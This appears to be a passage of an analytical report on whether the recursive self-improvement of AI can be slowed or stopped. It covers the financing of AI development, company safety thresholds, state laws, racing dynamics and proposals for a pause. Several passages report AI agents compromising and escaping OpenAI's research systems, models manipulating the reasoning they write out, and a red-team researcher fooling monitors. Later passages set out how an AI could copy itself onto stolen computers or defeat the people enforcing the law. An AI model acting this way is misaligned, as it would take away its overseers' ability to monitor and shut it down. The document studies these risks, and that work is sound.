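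Their view of recursive self-improvement has changed more. In the 2025 guide, they said they had barely discussed it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence and considered researchers "nowhere close" to achieving it. In a footnote, they admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Narayanan told O'Reilly that even if it arrived, it would follow the usual patterns. In 2026, measuring progress towards it was the first item on STABL's research agenda. The founders still see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, but they now want an early warning in case they are wrong.

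This brings them closer to their opponents on some practical questions. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), a joint statement by Kapoor and others from both camps, supports independent audits of AI companies and opposes unmonitored self-improvement.

The new position also contains a tension, because Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability but want to reform them so that people can benefit from AI sooner. Successful reform would remove some of the delay that gives society time to adapt. Faster drug trials would be welcome, but a government that made it easier to hand decisions to AI in policing or finance would also weaken a limit on how fast AI is adopted. The pace that institutions set is therefore partly a political choice, and governments under pressure to increase economic growth could choose to speed it up.

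### AI as a technology like markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, all of which help people use information that other people have gathered. The group, which consists of a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, rejects the idea that these models are independent agents in the making.

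In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi build on the work of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations. Simon argued that people cannot process enough information to find the best solution to most problems, so they settle for one that is good enough. Institutions help by simplifying the world. The price of wheat, for example, summarises harvests, transport costs and demand in a single number, so a baker can respond to a drought without knowing that it happened. A census similarly summarises a population for a government. They see a language model as a simplified representation of an enormous body of text, which people can question in ordinary language.

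Every simplification loses something. Training that improves a model's average performance can make it worse in rare cases, so the model may work poorly for people who seldom appear in its data, much as an official form fails someone whose circumstances do not fit its categories. Farrell and Shalizi would rather study how AI changes existing institutions than speculate about machines with interests of their own. They write that the "Singularity" began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution.

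The comparison of AI with markets has held up better than the comparison with libraries. Shalizi (2025) called language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". That is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026, because nobody could have retrieved a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one existed. Markets and research communities, though, regularly produce things that no member could have produced alone. A system of thousands of agents that share results has much in common with them. It also looks more like an agent than a language model answering a single question does, because it can pursue a set target for days.

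### Living with stronger optimisers

If this comparison is right, people have long experience of optimisers more capable than any individual. The chip industry makes millions of advanced chips, though no single person knows how to make one. Markets and companies also pass the test of recovering from disturbance. If a flood destroys a third of a country's wheat, the price rises, bakers use less, and farmers elsewhere send more. A large company can lose its founder and keep making money.

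This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it means a system can be far more capable than any person and still be under some human control. No person can match the world economy's capabilities, but governments tax it, break up monopolies and ban some products. They do this through courts, regulators and other institutions that are also more capable than individuals. Institutions that use AI might likewise be able to control it.

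However, people have often controlled institutions poorly. The East India Company, a trading business with its own army, ruled much of India before the British government took over in 1858. Companies have also sold products for decades while hiding the harm those products did.

Existing institutions are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or strike. They also work at human speed, so a regulator has some chance of keeping up with the companies it supervises. Both features have limited the damage, and an institution that relied mostly on AI would lack them. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the systems needed to govern and evaluate AI are already falling dangerously behind its advance.

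### A billion users and small gains

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such growth doesn't refute the prediction of slow diffusion, because "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to everyone overnight, but diffusion depends on how long people use it and what for.

In his World Bank slides, Narayanan noted that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each hour of use about 25% more productive. At the top of the range, 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week would use AI for 140 of their 4,000 hours and save 35 hours, less than one employee's working week. These figures predate the agents of 2026, which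 can take over whole tasks.

A technology can be widely used for a long time without raising productivity much. Narayanan compares AI with the internet, which is now part of most knowledge work but, according to his slides, has had only small effects on productivity.

Regulated work has changed slowly. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Most doctors used AI for something, but that included transcribing their notes. Doctors face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides showed forecasts that the profession would grow for decades.

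Kokotajlo's record also suggests that AI's abilities and its social effects develop in different ways. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo conceded to one of them that he had been wrong about AI's effects on society.

Some of their own evidence points the other way. They noted that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months but took another year to reach 200 million, and they read this as a sign that growth slows once curious early users have signed up. ChatGPT's user base has since grown sixfold. They also noted that almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. The earlier low use was therefore partly due to a badly designed menu, which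 OpenAI fixed in a single release, and not only to slow-changing habits.

Programmers have also adopted AI quickly. By February 2026, many developers were turning down METR's paid experiments because they did not want to work without AI. Adoption seems to be fast where the work is digital, errors are easy to correct and no regulator has to approve the change, conditions that also hold in much of AI research.

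Small productivity gains are consistent with both views, since Kokotajlo expects the largest effects to come after AI has taken over AI research. They are evidence against the prediction that early chatbots would transform the economy within a year or two. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

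### Laboratories that need no customers' permission

AI companies are the first to use the models they invent, so the software loop can avoid most of the delays in the four-stage account. A laboratory does not have to persuade hospitals, retrain accountants or wait for the law to change before its agents run more experiments. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI roughly quadrupled between August and October 2026. A few thousand programmers with a strong interest in AI can reorganise their work in weeks, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electricity.

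Narayanan answers this in his slides by arguing that AI has finished learning what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. If so, slow adoption also slows invention, because a model can gain experience of law or management only when lawyers and managers use it. AI development also depends on customers and investors to pay for the chips. This is a good argument that AI will improve slowly at jobs outside the laboratory, but it is less convincing for AI research, where a laboratory can generate much of the experience itself by running experiments.

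Kapoor and colleagues could also say that a very capable model inside a laboratory changes little until people use it outside. That is true of curing diseases or running factories, but slow adoption mostly restrains people who follow rules. A thief who steals a model, or an agent that escapes, can attack a hospital's computers without anyone's approval. The rise in AI-driven attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November came within about two months, while AI-designed drugs still have to go through years of trials. Harmful uses can therefore spread faster than beneficial ones. The agents that left OpenAI's systems also show that risks can arise without a company releasing a product.

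### When caution costs money

Institutions can set the pace only if they resist pressure to abandon their own safeguards. Suppose AI cuts the cost of processing an insurance claim from $100 to $20, and having a person check the decision adds $30. An insurer that keeps the check spends $50 processing each claim, while one that drops it spends $20. If customers cannot see the difference, the insurer without the check can charge less and take the business, so human control can disappear even if no manager wants less of it.

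Law can reverse the result. Suppose one in a hundred unchecked decisions causes harm for which a court awards $5,000, and human checks prevent these errors. The careless insurer then pays another $50 per claim on average, for a total of $70, which makes caution cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races are specific to particular industries and that each industry's regulators should deal with them. They compare AI accidents with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because people living near the stations bore the risk and objected.

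"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that rivalry between the United States and China has focused on developing models, but in 2025 it reported no matching rush to adopt AI recklessly. Its argument is stronger for hospitals and aviation, where accidents are visible and courts can identify who was responsible. It is weaker for the race to develop models, which drives the loop, and the paper excludes military AI from its analysis. Courts are also poorly suited to a harm that builds up across thousands of firms, when no single decision injures anyone enough to sue.

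### If institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) accept that AI may spread step by step, but argue that this alone could cause humanity to lose its influence permanently, even without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that sets out to seize power.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers, so they have to pay them and keep them reasonably content. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and find it hard to rule without some consent. If AI can do the work, pay for the state and enforce its orders, people lose much of this leverage, even if the constitution stays the same.

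Suppose taxes on people's wages and spending supply 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike that halves both would cost it 40% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and ordinary people only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Losing that much would no longer force the government to listen to the strikers, though it might still do so out of principle or habit.

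Losses in one area could also make losses in others more likely. Companies that depend less on workers would have more money for lobbying, and a government that depends more on those companies would have less reason to protect workers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. No single system or event would cause this, so better control of individual models would not prevent it.

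This does not require superintelligence. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of chief executives handing even high-level strategy to many separate AI systems, each with a narrow range of skills. Every system might stay within its permissions and pass its audits while people made fewer and fewer of the decisions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a lot to assume about a process that would hurt many people over many years. Workers who were losing their incomes would still have votes, and could demand taxes on AI, public ownership or limits on automation long before they lost all influence. They would not have time to do this in a sudden takeover.

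Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will make people unnecessary. They describe jobs as bundles of tasks and expect that as AI takes over some tasks, people will do more of the others and take on new ones, especially controlling AI. Radiology has followed this pattern so far. But the prediction depends on some valuable tasks remaining that AI does worse than people or that society reserves for people. If AI also became better than people at supervising AI, competition would push firms to automate that work too, and only law or custom would keep people in it.

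Institutions in most rich countries already support many people whose labour they don't need, including pensioners, children and people too ill to work. This shows that economic usefulness is not the only source of rights. It is weaker evidence about a world in which almost nobody is economically useful, because these groups now have relatives and allies who work, pay taxes and vote, and most workers expect to grow old themselves.

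Farrell and Shalizi would regard the problem as an old one. They write that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are often indifferent to what happens to individuals, and that managing earlier stages of industrialisation took broad social and political coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality and concentrated power, and propose protecting a free press and fair labour markets. Their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues here is fairly narrow. Both groups want people to strengthen their influence over institutions, but Kulveit and colleagues think this will take international coordination and major interventions based on new research. Industrial workers won the vote, shorter hours and social insurance while factories and armies could not function without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this dependence gave workers their leverage, people would need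 to secure new protections while institutions still depend on their work.

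## Whether people can slow or stop the loop

AI development still depends on people's decisions. Customers and investors pay for it, power companies supply the electricity, governments permit it, and managers decide when each training run starts. Any of these groups could in principle slow it down, though so far customers and investors have mostly sped it up.

### How money pays for the next round

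An AI company pays for its chips partly with revenue and partly with investors' money. Investors fund models that don't exist yet because they expect them to earn far more than today's. If a new model sells well, investors become more confident and pay for the compute for its successor.

Anthropic's accounts illustrate this. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost more than ten times the company's revenue in 2023 but 48% of it in early 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million.

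Anthropic has also promised to spend much more than it earns today. Huxiu puts its spending on compute at over $530 billion in the next eight to ten years, or $53–66 billion a year if spread evenly. To keep compute at 48% of revenue, Anthropic would need to take in $110–138 billion a year, about two and a half to three times its second-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic's $132 billion in cash would cover about two years of even payments on the lower figure, so a loss of confidence would not stop it immediately.

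But if investors lost confidence, raising money would become more expensive. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling 5% of itself. If its value halves, it has to sell 10% to raise the same amount.

In November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The deal raises the chipmaker's sales and the AI company's capacity, but both companies then depend on the same forecast of demand. The Bank warned that trouble in one part of the financial system is more likely to spread to others because of such links.

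AI borrowing is large enough to matter outside the industry. The Bank of England expects the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Adding leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to existing debt brings these companies' potential exposure to just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

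A financial crash could slow AI without anyone intending it to. It would most affect the loops that need new chips and factories. The software loop can run on existing chips, which a bankrupt company's creditors would want to rent out rather than switch off.

Until a crash happens, the need for money gives companies a reason to speed up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Its founders hold a special share that should let them keep running the company, so outside shareholders could not easily vote to make it go faster. Outside shareholders' influence comes from how much they will pay for its shares.

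### A threshold for automated research

Several AI companies have written rules for when their models become dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for automated AI research, which the company can reach in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
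- AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to speed progress up further.

Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives the example of a laboratory that normally gets three times as much compute and three times as much efficiency each year, for a combined gain of nine times. At double speed, it would gain 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year. The company has to compare the new pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, so one unusually good model can't set the baseline.

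Anthropic rated the danger from automated research as "low" in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, noted that the company expressed less confidence in this than before because its best tests had become too easy. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have passed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not passed the threshold by 15 July. Cotra, who read METR's later assessment without seeing the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had passed it by November.

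Anthropic soon reached the same conclusion. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. In the 26 October version, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

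Letting a forecast trigger the threshold makes sense, because benchmark scores show a change in pace only after the research is done. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR saw much of the relevant evidence and could not publish most of it.

Passing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for threats, attempt ambitious security projects, and examine its models more systematically for harmful aims. The logs could help a good deal. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

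In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced this promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include security that could withstand the strongest states and controls that even the chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone, because if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That reason may be sound, but the company's best-known safeguard for slowing its own development now depends on what its rivals do.

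### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI has interrupted its own model training. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service it used to train models, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI says that most of the training that continued on its Astra models during the pause was to test the new safeguards.

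On 7 August the company confined work on Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence of the model's hacking ability. The computing capacity devoted to Astra's reinforcement learning fell by a further 59% in the following week, but the capacity devoted to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using around a quarter of the total capacity and that the total fell by only about 2%.

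Researchers with idle chips found other uses for them, so a rule that restricts one model may barely slow a company's research as a whole. OpenAI similarly concludes that any discussion of the pace of AI should include what happens to the compute that new controls free up. A company could reserve this compute for safety research, but no rule currently requires it to.

OpenAI's stated policy is to slow or stop work on any system it cannot make safe enough. It admits that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. It also wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

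Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, went further on the same day, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

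Pachocki has technical reasons for this. To monitor its models, OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. He reports that this method is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating what they write. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. That would slow development naturally, but only in a company that refused to use agents it could not monitor.

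In the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the essay appeared days after the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. By November, OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra.

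### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
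| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these duties requires a company to ask permission before it starts a training run or uses a new model internally. California comes closest to regulating internal use, because large developers must send summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use to the state. But a company that reports a risk can keep using the model without breaching that duty.

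California can fine AI developers for breaking their published frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks themselves. Anthropic addresses the California law, SB 53, in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so missing a goal in that policy would not automatically break the law. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is what Anthropic takes in about every 11 minutes at its second-quarter rate.

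The laws could still slow development indirectly. An incident report might alarm investors or persuade a legislature to act, and California gives some protection to employees who reveal that a company is hiding a danger. But these effects take time. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, and Kokotajlo forecasts that companies will probably have automated their research by then.

### Why each company continues

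Other senior figures besides Pachocki want a slower pace. Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Leading scientists at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a request for the United States to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. Game theory offers an explanation of why people who call for a slowdown keep developing AI.

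Imagine two companies that each choose whether to slow down. The numbers rate each outcome from 0, the worst, to 4, the best.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by continuing in either case. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down together.

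The result depends on rating a win in the race at 4. A company that believed a race would probably end in disaster might rate winning at only 2. Slowing down would then be the better choice whenever its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. Trust and inspection matter a great deal in this version, whereas in the original one A would continue even if it were certain that B had stopped. Anthropic has a policy that suits the version with the lower rating. The policy commits it to following its own recommendations for the industry where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

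A law could also change the payoffs. If it imposed a 2-point penalty for continuing, the 4 would fall to 2 and the 1 to −1, and each company would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. A fine of 11 minutes' revenue is too small to have this effect.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to supply less. Customers might see a joint delay of better models as such an agreement.

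On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

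Caution about a broad antitrust exemption is reasonable, since companies could use it to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. But antitrust law is an obstacle mainly to private agreements. A company that slows down on its own, or because a law requires it, hasn't made an agreement with anyone. The antitrust problem is therefore more a reason to adopt public rules than a reason not to slow down.

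### Christiano's pause and the case against it

Christiano proposes pausing algorithmic progress until laboratories can protect their models and research secrets. According to Patel, Christiano worries that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

The proposal focuses on algorithms because a thief can copy them. Suppose a leading company has 100 units of compute and a rival has 20. The leader finds a method that makes every unit ten times as useful, and the rival steals it. The rival's 20 units can now do as much as 200 could before, twice the leader's original capacity. If the leader then stops to make its system safe, the rival can keep advancing. Better security beforehand would give the leader time to pause for that work.

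A pause of this kind would be hard to verify. A data centre uses about as much electricity when its owner is testing new algorithms as when it is serving customers, so inspectors would need access to the company's records and staff. Companies could also keep improving AI by training larger models with the methods they already have.

Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause, and Patel subtitled his conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that seemed unnecessary might use up public support that a later one would need. The case for waiting depends on people having enough warning later, which is doubtful if AI could make several years of progress in one year.

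Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much more capable models quickly is to defend against other people's AI, which will attack computer systems and may help to design new diseases. He also notes that progress in safety has usually come with progress in ability. For example, developers could not read a model's reasoning until they had built models that reasoned in words. These are good reasons to continue some research during a pause, but they do not require companies to go at full speed, and Pachocki himself rejects racing ahead at all costs.

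Chips would also accumulate during a pause in algorithmic research. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, researchers would have almost seven times as much for testing new ideas after a two-year pause, and progress might then jump. The pause's benefit would depend on whether companies had used the time to improve their security and learn how to control their models. Christiano gives no single current method better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

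One objection to a pause is that a careful company that stopped would hand the lead to a careless one. This objection is strong when only one company pauses and much weaker when all of them do. The same problem arises between countries, because American companies would not want to stop while Chinese ones continued. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

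### Competition as the self-sustaining process

One reading of this record is that the loop already sustains itself, with people as part of it. Competition between companies and between states keeps AI development going, and development recovers when a company drops out. Company leaders may want a slower pace, but each can change only their own company's choice.

The events of 2026 fit this reading well. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because other companies might not pause, and it continued when it met its own threshold for automated research. OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for a slowdown while his company worked towards an automated researcher. Share prices now reflect expectations of rapid growth, so a company that slowed would also find it harder to pay for the compute it had promised to buy.

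The claim that "no participant can leave" is too strong. OpenAI halted an important part of its training for two weeks and remained one of the leaders. Anthropic's founders control their company and could accept a lower share price. How much a company loses by leaving depends on how long it stays out and how far behind its rivals are, so even a company acting alone can pause briefly. The claim is more convincing for a pause of a year.

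### Why the process can still be stopped

On the other reading, the loop continues because people keep supplying what it needs, and they could stop. The leading models run in large data centres that are easy to find and cannot move. Their chips come from a handful of suppliers, and most of the computing capacity added in recent years is in the United States. The US government alone could therefore halt most of the world's frontier training by ordering data centre operators to stop, and could cut off their electricity if they refused.

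METR found that AI agents could not yet set up a rogue deployment that would survive a company's determined effort to shut it down, but it expected this to change.

The two readings answer different questions. Competition explains why a single company is unlikely to stop the industry by halting its own work. The industry's dependence on chips and electricity shows that a government, or a few governments together, could stop it. The payoffs in the table don't rule this out, because a government can change them for every company at once.

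The weakness of this second reading is that those with the power to stop the loop may not use it. Governments compete too, and an American halt would leave China's smaller stock of chips running. A sudden stop would also cut off hundreds of millions of users and hurt the lenders and suppliers behind those $4 trillion of exposures. As the industry grows, a government would lose more by stopping it, even if its power to do so stays the same.

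### What would end the dependence

For AI to escape these brakes altogether, several things would have to change, and they would probably not happen together.

Research staff are likely to become unnecessary first. Once AI can choose its own experiments and judge the results, employees can no longer slow the work by refusing to do it. Managers could still stop the process, but fewer people would understand it. According to the prospectus that Zinner examined, Anthropic may lose sight of parts of its own research, which people may then find hard to understand and control.

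Investors would lose their power to slow or stop the loop if AI earned enough to pay for its own compute, or if software kept improving for a long time on chips its developer already owned. Anthropic's first operating profit is a small step towards the first condition, though its spending commitments still far exceed its income.

Suppliers and power companies would still be able to slow or stop the loop until robots could build, run and repair chip factories and power stations. An AI that had copied itself onto many stolen computers would still need electricity, but no single operator could switch it off, and cutting power to all of those computers might also cut it to everyone else.

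The law would stop working if an AI, or the people directing it, could defeat the officials sent to enforce it. Only this would make the process impossible to stop rather than just expensive to stop. A government could also give up its power long before then, by letting hospitals, banks and its own army depend so heavily on AI that it would not dare to order a shutdown.
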